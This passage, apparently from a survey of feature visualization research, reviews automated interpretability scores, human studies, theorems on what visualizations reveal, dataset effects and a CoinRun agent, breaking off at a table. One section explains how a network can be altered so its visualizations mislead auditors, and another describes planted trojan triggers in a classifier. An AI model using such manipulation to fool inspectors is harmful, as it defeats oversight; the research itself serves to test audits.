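### Replacing the participants with a program

Human trials are slow and expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the choice between two photographs in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look to people. DreamSim converts each image into a list of numbers and measures the similarity of two images as the cosine of the angle between their lists.

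Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. Let q⁺ be the photograph that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ the one that doesn't. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between a photograph q and the images in E. For each photograph, the program calculates how much more it resembles the strong set than the weak one:

Δ₊ = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

Δ₋ = s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)

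The program favours the right photograph if Δ₊ is larger than Δ₋. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), turns the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

The constant α controls how quickly the probability moves away from one half as the difference grows. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials with different photographs.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel fitted α to human scores for 5% of the units that people had rated, and report a value of 0.16. The printed formula multiplies the difference by α, but it seems that it should divide by α instead. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the difference is at most 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 could not produce a score above about 0.65, yet some units score 0.99.

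Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak set, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is −0.1, and dividing their difference by 0.16 gives p = σ(0.4/0.16), or about 0.92.

To validate the score, the researchers compared it with existing human results for 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 participants per unit. The correlation was 0.80 across individual units. They estimate that random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. Across network averages, the Pearson correlation was 0.98.

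They also used the score to predict how well people would do on untested units. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, then ran the task with 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between the predictive score and the new human scores was 0.85.

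The program is a good substitute for people on this task, but the task's weaknesses still apply. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.3 to both sets, and so gives no information about the unit, while q⁻ has a similarity of 0.2 to the strong set and 0.5 to the weak set. The difference is 0.3 and p is about 0.87. The program succeeds by elimination, much like the participants who could rule out corn.

The main validation also used dataset examples as the reference images, and the score depends on the kind of reference image. A high score from dataset examples means that the photographs that activate a unit look alike, but activation maximization may still produce an illegible picture of that unit. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour.

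Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, gave a version of the task to GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model. They studied 1,000 features found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. Each test pair had two photographs that the vision network represented similarly overall but that activated the feature to very different degrees.

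For bird photographs and the vision model DINOv3, the program was right 62.8% of the time when given a written description of the feature and 66.3% when given strongly activating examples. Adding weakly activating examples raised this to 73.0%, and accuracy also rose on the other three datasets tested. Gu and colleagues conclude that seeing examples with and without a feature is highly informative. The program could also have made this gain by elimination, but similar pairs make it harder to rule out a photograph by its subject alone, which favours their explanation.

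They also changed a feature's activation inside the network and converted the result back into an image, which gave the program a picture of the change's effect. With strongly activating examples alone, accuracy for DINOv3 was 74.7% on ImageNet, where subjects vary widely, and 66.3% on birds. Adding the converted images lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 71.4% but raised it on birds to 68.2%. None of these images came from activation maximization. The two datasets differed in their features as well as their photographs, so the gap between their scores has more than one possible cause, and raw scores from different datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

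### Pointing and naming

After their control experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that had no answer options to rule out. They explained each feature with a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them. In one task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

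The scoring of clicks allows for the fact that some features cover most of an image and others only a small part. A program makes a heatmap of the new photograph, showing how much each region contributes to the feature's activation. Let P be the share of pixels with heatmap values no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and M the same share for the heatmap's average value. For a click above the average, the score is

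0.5 + 0.5 (P − M)/(1 − M)

A click at an average location scores 0.5, and one at the best possible location scores 1. If the average heatmap value, M, is 0.6, a click where the value, P, is 0.8 scores 0.75. A similar formula covers clicks where P is below M. Because the heatmap is itself an estimate, the researchers rescored the clicks with a second way of making heatmaps. The scores were lower, but the networks ranked in broadly the same order.

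The study analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers. Median click scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, well above chance. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but that network ranked last both on click scores and on agreement between people's descriptions. Six networks provide only weak evidence about how confidence relates to accuracy in general, but the result shows that people can find an explanation clear and still make relatively poor use of it. Everyone saw the MACO image together with photographs and heatmaps, so the study cannot isolate the synthetic image's contribution.

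Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well synthetic images matched a word or a set of strongly activating photographs, and to describe images in their own words. The word-matching and description tasks measure how legible the images are. Asking people to locate the feature in a new photograph also tests whether the images represent it correctly.

### Networks altered to mislead

All these studies leave the unit unchanged and test whether people can use its images. Geirhos and colleagues investigated whether a visualization has to reflect a unit's ordinary behaviour at all. They call a method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing what the unit does on relevant test data.

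They demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Take one existing output F that responds to feathers, and another, D, that responds to donuts. A separate classifier E inspects the input and gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during a search. With a large constant k, the new output is in effect

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, which makes the first term zero and leaves A = F. During a search, E is 0 and A = D. The new output therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximization produces an image of a donut. The classification is easy because a search starts from noise and its images stay clearly distinguishable from photographs at every step.

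The researchers gave every class output the wrong visualization in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also replaced D with a filter that contained a chosen picture, which produced units whose visualization was the Mona Lisa.

A second construction, which needs no classifier, adds a component that stays at zero for photographs and switches on only at the much higher activations that a search reaches. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing accuracy. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2025) later showed that further training can make visualizations misleading without changing the architecture, and proposed a defence.

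These experiments show that a unit's visualization can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, though they do not show that ordinary training produces misleading visualizations. The practical risk arises when someone inspects a network that another party trained. For example, a company could alter the visualizations to hide something from a regulator, so Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on them for such audits.

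### Different activations inside the network

For unaltered networks, Geirhos and colleagues propose comparing how visualizations and photographs activate earlier layers. A good visualization of the "cat" output should activate roughly the same units there as photographs of cats do. They used class outputs because researchers know what each one should respond to.

For each layer of GoogLeNet, one study calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images cause, and rescaled it so that 1 is the average for photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes. Visualizations compared with photographs of their own class scored near 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the scores rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations caused by a synthetic image of a cat were about as similar to those caused by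 photographs of cats as the activations caused by a photograph of a pizza would be.

Differences in the earliest layers could be harmless, since an image might have unusual colours or edges and still show the right object. Geirhos and colleagues give more weight to differences in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They conclude that the visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

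That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Photographs of aeroplanes usually share a blue sky, which activates many units. A visualization that shows only the aeroplane would lose that similarity even if it were accurate. But missing backgrounds alone seem unlikely to explain why same-class similarity almost vanishes across two thirds of a network.

Geirhos and colleagues treat passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. VITAL, which copies the activation statistics of photographs, would probably do well on such a check even though its standard images of a class don't depend on the class output.

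### What a maximum reveals about a function

The third argument from Geirhos and colleagues is mathematical. Knowing where a function reaches its highest value generally reveals little about its values elsewhere.

Their theorem treats a unit as a function f that assigns an activation between 0 and 1 to every image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It assumes a perfect search that returns the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations. A user may apply any rule, called a decoder, to predict f(x) for every image x from this information. The decoder's error is its largest mistake on any image.

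A decoder that predicts the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations for every image has an error of at most half the range between them. By the theorem, no decoder can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that f is a neural network, or a neural network trained to minimise its error on a dataset. For any such f and any decoder, there is another function f′ of the same kind, with the same visualizations, on which the decoder's error is at least half the range.

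For example, suppose the activation f depends on a single pixel, with a minimum of f(0) = 0 and a maximum of f(1) = 1. The activation might stay near 0 until just before the pixel reaches 1, or it might jump to nearly 1 as soon as the pixel leaves 0. The visualizations are the same in both cases, but at a pixel value of 0.5 the true activation is close to 0 in the first case and close to 1 in the second. Any prediction from the visualizations is therefore badly wrong for at least one of them.

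A second theorem concerns the easier task of deciding only whether f(x) is closer to the highest or the lowest activation. Success is again not guaranteed for neural networks. It is guaranteed for a function that changes slowly, if the user knows a small enough limit on how fast it can change. Exact prediction is possible only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

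The result is consistent with the linear unit discussed earlier, whose optimal image is its own weight vector, because the two searches limit the image differently. Suppose two linear units have weights (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). When each pixel may range from 0 to 1, the best image for both units is (1, 1) and the worst is (0, 0), with activations of 1 and 0. The visualizations are identical, yet the image (1, 0) gives 0.1 in one unit and 0.9 in the other. If the search instead fixes the length of the image, each unit's best image points along its own weights, and the maximum activation gives their size. A user who knew that the unit was linear could then predict its activation for any image. Units in deeper layers are not linear, so fixing the length doesn't solve the problem in general.

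The theorems show that any prediction could be wrong for some function with the same visualizations. They don't show that ordinary training tends to produce such a function. They also cover mistakes on every possible grid of pixels, including static that no camera would record. They are consistent with the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured, because participants in that experiment chose between extreme examples drawn from real photographs.

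Geirhos and colleagues say that visualizations are useful. In their conference poster, they conclude that the method suits exploration and forming hypotheses, but that researchers should not use it for confirmation. They also recommend combining it with other evidence, such as dataset examples, although other researchers have shown that these can also be manipulated.

### Looking for planted faults

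Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, the best-known defenders of feature visualization, described it as one of the most promising ways to make networks interpretable, but added that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. Geirhos and colleagues, who quote them, disagree with them mainly about how far to trust an image before someone checks it.

One way to test whether a clear image is a true one is to hide something in a network and see whether people can find it. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest of this kind, which used an ImageNet classifier with 16 planted faults, called trojans. Each trojan makes the network misclassify an image in a particular way when a trigger appears. Some triggers are small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network label the image "bullfrog". Others are styles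 that cover the whole image, such as a jaguar pattern, or ordinary objects, such as a fork.

Entrants submitted pictures or captions for 12 of the faults, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. Yun and colleagues beat that with an image generator they had tuned to produce patches that fool the network. The other four faults were secret, and entrants could use any means to find their triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

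The entry closest to ordinary activation maximization was Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow. It optimises pixels directly, with only random transformations and a light penalty on high frequencies. They kept the priors weak to avoid adding plausible details that the network never learned. Using this method, they identified three of the four secret triggers but mistook the potted plant for a Christmas tree.

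Maximizing the class logit tended to bring out the normal features of the class and obscure the planted one, so the search needed a different target. An image can therefore accurately show a unit's strongest features and still leave out the one that matters for safety.

Two entries found all four secret triggers. One was the generator from Yun and colleagues. The other, TextCAVs, produces no images but lists words for concepts that affect a class. Both compared the faulty network with a normal one, which someone investigating an unknown fault might not have. Entrants also knew that faults existed and which wrong answers they caused. The competition is therefore good evidence that synthetic images can reveal real properties of a network when people know roughly where to look, but weaker evidence about searches without such clues.

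Across the competition and the earlier benchmark, several methods helped people identify all the patch and object triggers, but the style triggers remained difficult. A weak effect on the network doesn't explain this difficulty, because the four style triggers produced the intended wrong answer in 82 to 100% of cases, compared with 18 to 43% for the object triggers.

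## Handwritten digits, photographs and brain scans

Erhan and colleagues were the first to claim that simple data give clearer pictures, and their networks were very different from the classifiers of later work. One was a deep belief net, which learns layer by layer to model the patterns in the layer below. The other was a stacked denoising auto-encoder, in which each layer learns to restore a deliberately corrupted input. Both had three hidden layers, and the published pictures for digits come from networks trained without labels.

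The networks were trained separately on 2.5 million distorted versions of MNIST digits and on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 × 12 pixels. In the first layer, the image that most activates a neuron is the neuron's own weight vector. In networks like these, it often looks like a pen stroke for digits and a short edge for photographs. Deeper layers gave more complex images. For digits, some of the third-layer images looked like "pseudo-digits". For the patches, the deep belief net's second layer produced gratings (regular stripes), and the auto-encoder's second and third layers produced corners, among other patterns.

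Most of these images show parts of things rather than whole digits or scenes. Erhan and colleagues also sampled from the deep belief net by fixing one unit at its highest value and letting the network generate matching inputs. For digits, the average of these samples almost always looked like a digit or two overlapping digits. Activation maximization gave sharper patterns, which they found more interesting, but they had no objective measure for comparing the two methods.

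The generated samples also give a rough idea of how simple each dataset is. For the 12 × 12 patches, all the samples for a unit showed much the same pattern. For digits there were one or two patterns per unit, and for the 20 × 20 patches there were many. By this measure the small patches were at least as simple as the digits, so the 2009 results are better evidence for a difference between small and larger pieces of photographs than for a difference between digits and photographs. The larger patches also have 400 pixels instead of 144, so each first-layer neuron had nearly three times as many weights to learn, which alone could have made the images worse.

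### Patterns that fool a digit network

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) compared an MNIST network with an ImageNet network and reported a much worse result for digits. The MNIST network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with an error rate of 0.94%. The ImageNet network was AlexNet, which is larger and deeper.

The main experiments in "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" search for images by simulated evolution instead of gradient ascent. For each class, the program stores the image that has scored the highest softmax probability, which the paper calls confidence. It repeatedly picks a stored image, changes it at random, and keeps the new version for any class in which it scores higher than the current best. In one set of experiments, each pixel mutates independently. In another, a small network computes every pixel from its position,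 so one mutation to that network can change the whole image and easily produce symmetry or repetition.

| Network and data | How the image mutates | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, MNIST | Regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

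When each pixel varied independently, the search took fewer than 50 generations to find static-like images for all ten digits that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. On AlexNet, the same kind of search reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. The regular patterns scored far higher on AlexNet, with a median confidence close to the 86.7% that the network gives to photographs it classifies correctly, but people would not recognise most of them either.

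Nguyen and colleagues had suspected that MNIST networks are easy to fool because a training set of 60,000 images is small enough to allow overfitting, or learning accidental details of the examples. This would also explain why confidence on ImageNet was lowest for dogs and cats, which have far more training images than other kinds of object. But dogs and cats also have more classes, and the paper offers this as a second explanation, because an image that scores highly as a Japanese spaniel has to score low as every other spaniel.

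The number of classes can affect how large a logit the target class needs to reach a given confidence. Suppose there are K classes and all the wrong ones have a logit of 0. A confidence of 99.99% then requires a target logit z with exp(z) = 9,999 × (K − 1). Whatever the network has learned about each class, z is about 11.4 for ten classes and about 16.1 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

The search was also harder on ImageNet, because a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has about 250 times as many values to set as an MNIST digit. Gradient ascent works much better than random mutation on images of this size. Nguyen and colleagues used it on AlexNet and reached 99.99% confidence with images that were again mostly unrecognisable. Such images evidently exist for the ImageNet network too, but are harder to find by mutation. The paper shows no gradient-ascent images for MNIST, so it does not directly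 compare the two datasets using the method that feature visualization normally uses.

In a further experiment, the researchers added a class for fooling images, filled it with the patterns they had evolved, and retrained each network. The effect depended on the dataset. For ImageNet, median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but for MNIST, fifteen rounds of retraining didn't help. The researchers suspect that such patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits, which is plausible, since a digit is little more than a few smooth strokes on an empty background.

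Simple training data are not enough to make an image legible. The patterns for MNIST contained only traces of the digits, such as vertical bars for a 1 and a horizontal bar in the lower half for a 2. A bar in the right place may be nearly all that a network needs to distinguish a 2 from the other nine digits, in which case adding the rest of the digit would do little to raise the network's confidence.

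Erhan and colleagues got interpretable images from digits partly because they fixed the length of the image and studied units inside the network. Their training may also have mattered. Nguyen and colleagues explain fooling images mainly by arguing that a classifier learns only boundaries between classes, so images far from any real example can still fall deep inside a class. The networks of 2009 had learned to model or restore their inputs, which requires capturing whole strokes. Erhan and colleagues did report similar observations after training with labels, but those networks had started from the weights learned without labels. No experiment separates the effect of digits from the effect of training without labels.

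*An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) uses a "typical" 5 from an MNIST network as its example of a class image and adds that such images tend to look unnatural without further restrictions.

### Fewer classes and tidier classes

No study considered here trains the same architecture on digits and on photographs at the same resolution and then visualizes both networks with the same image prior. Some come closer to this comparison by changing ImageNet.

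In *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, Punjabi and Katsaggelos (2017) trained the classifier VGG-16 on only four ImageNet classes: tree frog, flamingo, pool table and hamburger. They compared its class images with those from a VGG-16 trained on all 1,000 classes. The two networks had the same architecture except for the size of the last layer. They used the same method and the same weak prior for both, smoothing the image every four steps.

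Images from the network with 1,000 classes were easier to recognize than those from the network with four, even though the four-class task was simpler. The 1,000-class images showed frog eyes, flamingo necks, pool balls and hamburger buns. The four-class network reached 93% accuracy, but early in training its images were green lines for the frog and pink shapes for the flamingo, and even at the end they did not really resemble the objects.

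It also came with far fewer training photographs, 4,800 instead of about 1.3 million. A second experiment partly deals with this problem. Punjabi and Katsaggelos took a network already trained on all of ImageNet and continued its training on the four classes. The new images were better than those from the network trained from scratch, and one seemed to show red balls lined up on felt. But they were still less detailed than the images for 1,000 classes, even though this network had learned from the full set of photographs. The researchers conclude that a network develops features only as complex as its task requires. For example, pink is a good enough clue when the only alternatives are a frog, a table and a hamburger. Punjabi and Katsaggelos judged four images per network by eye, so the evidence is only suggestive.

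Simplifying the data in a different way had the opposite effect. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports that some classes gave a whole, centred object, while others gave blobs of texture or an object pushed to one side. The researchers took the photographs showing a standard view of the object out of five troublesome classes (school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest) and put them into five new classes. They then trained a network on all 1,005 classes and visualized it with the generator described earlier.

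For the new classes, activation maximization produced standard views, such as an entire bus with wheels and windows or a standing terrier. For what remained of the old classes, it produced the same sort of fragments as before. Standard views had made up only 2% of the school bus photographs and 18% of the cup photographs, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, two classes whose generated images had been coherent from the start. Classes whose photographs show several facets seem to produce less coherent images.

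This is the best evidence for the claim that simple data help, because the tidy and untidy classes share a network, a resolution and a prior. But the network may partly have memorised a small set of buses. A class has about 1,300 photographs, so 2% of the school buses is about 26, and the researchers used altered copies to bring each new class back up to the usual size.

Training on fewer classes seems to make the images less detailed, and less variation within each class seems to make them more coherent. MNIST has few classes and little variation within them, so its images should be less detailed but more coherent than those from ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with a lot of variation, so by this reasoning its images should be worse than those from either MNIST or ImageNet.

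There is little evidence on CIFAR-10. The early papers by Erhan, Nguyen, Olah and their colleagues contain no images from networks trained on it. In the VITAL test described earlier, the Fourier method's CIFAR-10 images scored barely better than guessing, while its ImageNet images scored 6.7%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 names. This difference fits the prediction, although VITAL's own CIFAR-10 images were mostly recognisable.

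Small photographs were also difficult at the time of the first experiments. In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) reports that earlier researchers had struggled to learn good filters from the tiny colour photographs that were the source of CIFAR-10. He describes a way of training a generative model on these images that learned features like those in the human visual cortex. Low resolution did not guarantee clean features, even in the first layer, and the training method made a large difference.

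### Scrambled photographs, objects and scenes

The effect of the training data on clarity is uncertain, but their effect on content is easy to see. The permuted-colour experiment described earlier was one of three with the same design. One of the others used blurred photographs, and the other used photographs cut into quarters and rejoined in random order. Each network learned 2,000 classes, half with ordinary ImageNet photographs and half with altered copies, so only the photographs differed. Images for the ordinary classes had sharp detail and often a coherent object, while those for the altered classes had washed-out detail or cut-up objects.

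These results provide less evidence about whether simple data help. Blurred photographs are simpler than sharp ones in that they contain less information. The images made from them were less clear, but faithful images of blurred data should be blurry.

Comparing networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of scenes, tests how the subject of the training photographs affects the synthesized images. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* examines a version of AlexNet trained on 2.5 million photographs to distinguish 205 kinds of place. The paper's ImageNet network, CaffeNet, differs only slightly from AlexNet, and both were used with the same generator. Images synthesized for the Places network's class outputs showed recognisable scenes.

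Some units in the fifth layer of the Places network responded to objects such as water towers and fountains. The training labels were only for scenes, so the network must have developed these detectors because the objects help to identify places. People had earlier worked out what such units respond to by looking at highlighted regions of real photographs, and the synthetic images generally led to the same answers. Sometimes the synthetic images added detail, for example by showing that a unit that fires for television screens also fires for the people on them.

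In the networks' last hidden layers, units trained on objects and units trained on scenes both gave images that seemed to blend several things. Someone who compared only those layers might conclude that both datasets give unclear images.

Places and ImageNet are both large, varied collections of photographs, so this comparison can't show how simpler data would affect the images. A third dataset in the same paper introduces other differences. It contains 13,320 videos of human activities, and the images made for a network trained to recognise those activities were less sharp. The researchers suggest that activities may differ too much from the object photographs used to train the generator, or that the network's heavily modified architecture was the cause.

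An image may also show accidental associations in the data. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch" and got branches without birds. They then removed the bird from a real photograph and gave it to the network, and its caption still included a bird. A viewer who expected a bird might have dismissed the synthetic images as failures, although they correctly showed what triggered the caption.

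### Brain scans

In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022) applied the method to magnetic resonance scans. They trained a five-layer convolutional network to classify the sex of 1,854 people from three-dimensional brain scans. They also trained two-dimensional versions on slices of those scans, about half of which contained an artificial lesion. The lesions were round with blurred edges in one dataset and square with sharp edges in the other.

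Plain optimisation gave nothing useful, so the experiments started from noise, added a penalty, and tested other constraints, including random changes of brightness, rotations, shifts, resizing, cropping and two kinds of smoothing. Most had side effects. Rotating, shifting or resizing the image left artefacts at its edges. One smoothing filter removed too much, while total variation smoothing was gentler. Some combinations worked better than single methods; for instance, changes in brightness softened the artefacts from rotation.

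In the first layer, the images from all three networks showed wavy, zebra-like stripes. In the second, the images for the square lesions contained square spots. In the third, rectangles filled one image for the square lesions, and one for the round lesions looked like a honeycomb. The fourth and fifth layers produced more intricate versions of these shapes. The images from the sex classifier were much blurrier, and those from its deeper layers were hard to interpret.

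The comparison between square and round lesions is well controlled, because the networks had the same design and training settings and received the same number of slices at the same resolution. Their images differed as the lesions did, with hard edges in one case and soft edges in the other. This again shows that the content of the training data carries over into the images. Because both tasks were about equally simple, the comparison doesn't test whether simpler tasks produce clearer images.

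The contrast between lesions and sex looks like a better test of the claim, and it appears to support it, since a square is simpler than whatever distinguishes male from female brains. However, the lesion networks also had more training examples (81,135 slices, compared with about 1,190 scans) and were more accurate (over 99%, compared with 92%). Eitel and colleagues think the sex classifier may not have finished learning, because its dataset was smaller and its task harder. They consider the difference between two and three dimensions negligible, though they didn't test this separately.

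Accuracy may be part of the explanation. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, the images from an ImageNet network started out blurry and became clearer as its accuracy rose during the first 200,000 steps of training. In *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Dimensional and Categorical Emotion Recognition in-the-wild* (2019), none of the images from an emotion recognition network was particularly understandable, but those for the categories it recognised best, such as neutral and sadness, showed more features. Within a good ImageNet network, however, the classes with the lowest accuracy give images as clear as the rest. The network mostly confuses those classes with very similar ones, such as sunglass with sunglasses.

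The sex classifier's images are also harder to judge. Eitel and colleagues knew what the lesions looked like because they had drawn them, but nobody has a mental picture of the pattern that distinguishes male from female brains, so even a perfect image of it might look meaningless. Eitel and colleagues suggest that future studies use disorders with a known visual sign, such as the "hummingbird" shape that radiologists see in progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease.

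### What the viewer already knows

Digits are easy to name because everyone knows their shapes and there are only ten. Suppose a picture makes the right label 50 times as plausible as each wrong label, and all labels were equally likely beforehand. With ten labels, the probability of the right one is 50/(50 + 9), or 85%. With 1,000 labels, it is 50/(50 + 999), or about 5%. The picture is equally informative in both cases, but it would seem much less clear to a viewer choosing among 1,000 labels.

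Familiarity adds to this effect. Anyone who reads numbers can recognize a rough vertical stroke as a 1, but even an excellent picture of a texture may match nothing the viewer has a word for. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that many of their regular patterns meant nothing at first but made some sense once a viewer knew the class. One for "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background. This was the researchers' own impression, which they didn't test on other people. Readers of *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, an online account of a small programming project, also wondered how much of the interpretation comes from the viewer.

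Researchers' own preferences as viewers also shaped the methods. An essay by the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that people who develop feature visualization keep a change to the method only if it makes the images more intelligible to them. The papers support this. For the generator method, the researchers tried random combinations of settings and chose those that gave the best-looking images. Punjabi and Katsaggelos chose their smoothing filter because it made the images interpretable. The essay compares this to exploratory analysis in psychology, which is useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. If researchers keep methods because they produce intelligible images, those images are weak evidence that the network's features are intelligible.

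Like the choice of prior, this selection could favour simple or complex data, depending on which dataset the researchers used to tune the method.

A fair test would first need to be equally hard for every dataset. Viewers could match each image to one of ten small groups of real examples instead of naming it. Textures would then not be at a disadvantage for being harder to name than digits, and guessing would be right 10% of the time for every dataset. The groups should also be about equally easy to confuse across datasets, which the researchers could check beforehand with blurred photographs and digits.

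Even then, a crude image may be enough for digits. The pixel-by-pixel average of all the threes in MNIST probably still looks like a 3, while the average of all the photographs of terriers is a smudge. Let a be the accuracy with the synthetic images, b the accuracy with such averages and c the accuracy with real examples. The score

(a − b)/(c − b)

measures how far the synthetic images close the gap between a crude average and the real thing. If digits gave a = 90%, b = 50% and c = 100%, and photographs gave 70%, 10% and 85%, the raw accuracies would favour digits by 20 points, but both scores would be 0.8.

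To isolate the effect of familiarity, a researcher could train the same network on characters from a script that only some participants can read. If those participants matched the images much more accurately than the others, part of the advantage of digits would come from viewers' familiarity with them.

The researchers would also have to fix the search settings and publish them before seeing any images from the datasets under comparison. They should show images from a random sample of units, as the generator study did with 120 class images in its supplement, to participants who don't know the hypothesis. Choosing the settings by activation alone would avoid favouring recognisable images, since that study found no correlation between how strongly an image activates a unit and how recognisable it is. But the images from both datasets could then be too noisy to read. It is probably better to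 tune the settings on a third dataset and then keep them fixed, ideally with a second run using a different tuning dataset in case the first resembles one of the compared datasets more than the other.

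## Video games: narrow training data and unreadable images

A program can generate a video game's levels, so researchers can control how varied a network's training data is, which is hard to do with photographs. In 2020, a team used the game CoinRun to study how this variety affects what people can understand about a network. Their network played very well, and they used other methods to find units in it for coins, enemies and walls, but they learned almost nothing about it from activation maximization.

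### A network that plays CoinRun

The obstacles in CoinRun include buzzsaws and lava, and the coin is always at the far right of the level. The network receives one screen of 64 × 64 pixels at a time and has no memory of earlier ones. A still image doesn't show movement, so the game displays the character's horizontal and vertical speed as the shades of two small squares in the top left corner.

The network has five convolutional layers, with 16 channels in the first and 32 in each of the rest, followed by three non-convolutional layers. It outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each of the nine possible actions, and a value function, which estimates future reward. The coin is the only reward and loses 0.1% of its value with each time step, so the value function is effectively the probability of finishing the level, reduced for delay. A coin that the player is certain to reach in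 200 steps is worth 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, of one within reach.

The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward than expected. Training lasted about 2 billion time steps, and every new level was random. The finished network failed about 1 level in 200.

The researchers had simplified a standard design to make the network easier to interpret. Reducing the convolutional layers from 12 to 5 seemed to help most, which concentrated the object detectors in the third layer. A later project on a maze game called Heist, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, also used 5 convolutional layers to leave less to analyse.

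### Clouds of colour

The team compared their CoinRun network with GoogLeNet, the ImageNet classifier from earlier sections. For each network, they took the first three channels of a layer and searched for images that activate the neuron at the centre of each channel. In the first layer, the search produced similar patterns for both networks. In a middle layer, it worked well for GoogLeNet but produced only featureless clouds for the CoinRun network, often in extreme colours such as pure magenta or cyan.

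The researchers then tried to repair the method in several ways:

- They made the random shifts between steps larger and smaller than the original maximum of 8 pixels, an eighth of the image's width. They considered rotation and scaling less suitable, because the game never rotates or rescales its screens.
- They penalised strong activations in the first layer, to discourage extreme colours. The extreme region shrank, but the image was no clearer.
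- They changed the target. One alternative was a caricature, an image that exaggerates whatever a given screen activates. Another was a combination of channels instead of a single one.
- They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics for its characters and objects.
- They added noise to the training images, both independently for each pixel and in patterns that spread over neighbouring pixels. They also briefly tried training on images altered to mislead the network.

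None of these attempts noticeably improved the images. They varied enough that a badly chosen setting is an unlikely explanation, but none used a generator trained on game screens, which had already worked for Atari games.

### Object detectors that the search missed

Dataset examples gave a very different result. The researchers ran a few thousand game screens through the network and recorded the activations in the third layer. They then used non-negative matrix factorization, a standard technique, to find 16 directions (weighted combinations of channels), most of which were close to a single channel. For each direction, they cut out the screen patches that activated it most.

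Many of the patches were easy to name. One direction responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, and others to the left edge of a box or the end of a platform. A few had ambiguous labels, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The coin direction also responded to the speed square in the corner when it was white, which indicated that the character was moving right at full speed.

To find out which features influence the value function, the team used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that contributed to it. Let A(x) be the activations of a layer for a screen x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that the value is F(A(x)). The attribution is

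∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα ⊙ A(x)

where ∇F is the gradient of F and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The integral averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual size. Suppose there are two activations, 2 and 3, and F multiplies them to give 6. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the end point gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the output. The integral gives 3 and 3, which add up correctly.

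The researchers tested their reading of the features by removing some of them. If v is the direction for buzzsaws and h the activations at one position, the edited network uses

h − (h·v/‖v‖²) v

in place of h, which removes the part of the activations that points along v. If the direction really detects buzzsaws, the edited network should run into buzzsaws more often and play normally otherwise. The team tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded how often it failed for each reason.

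| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
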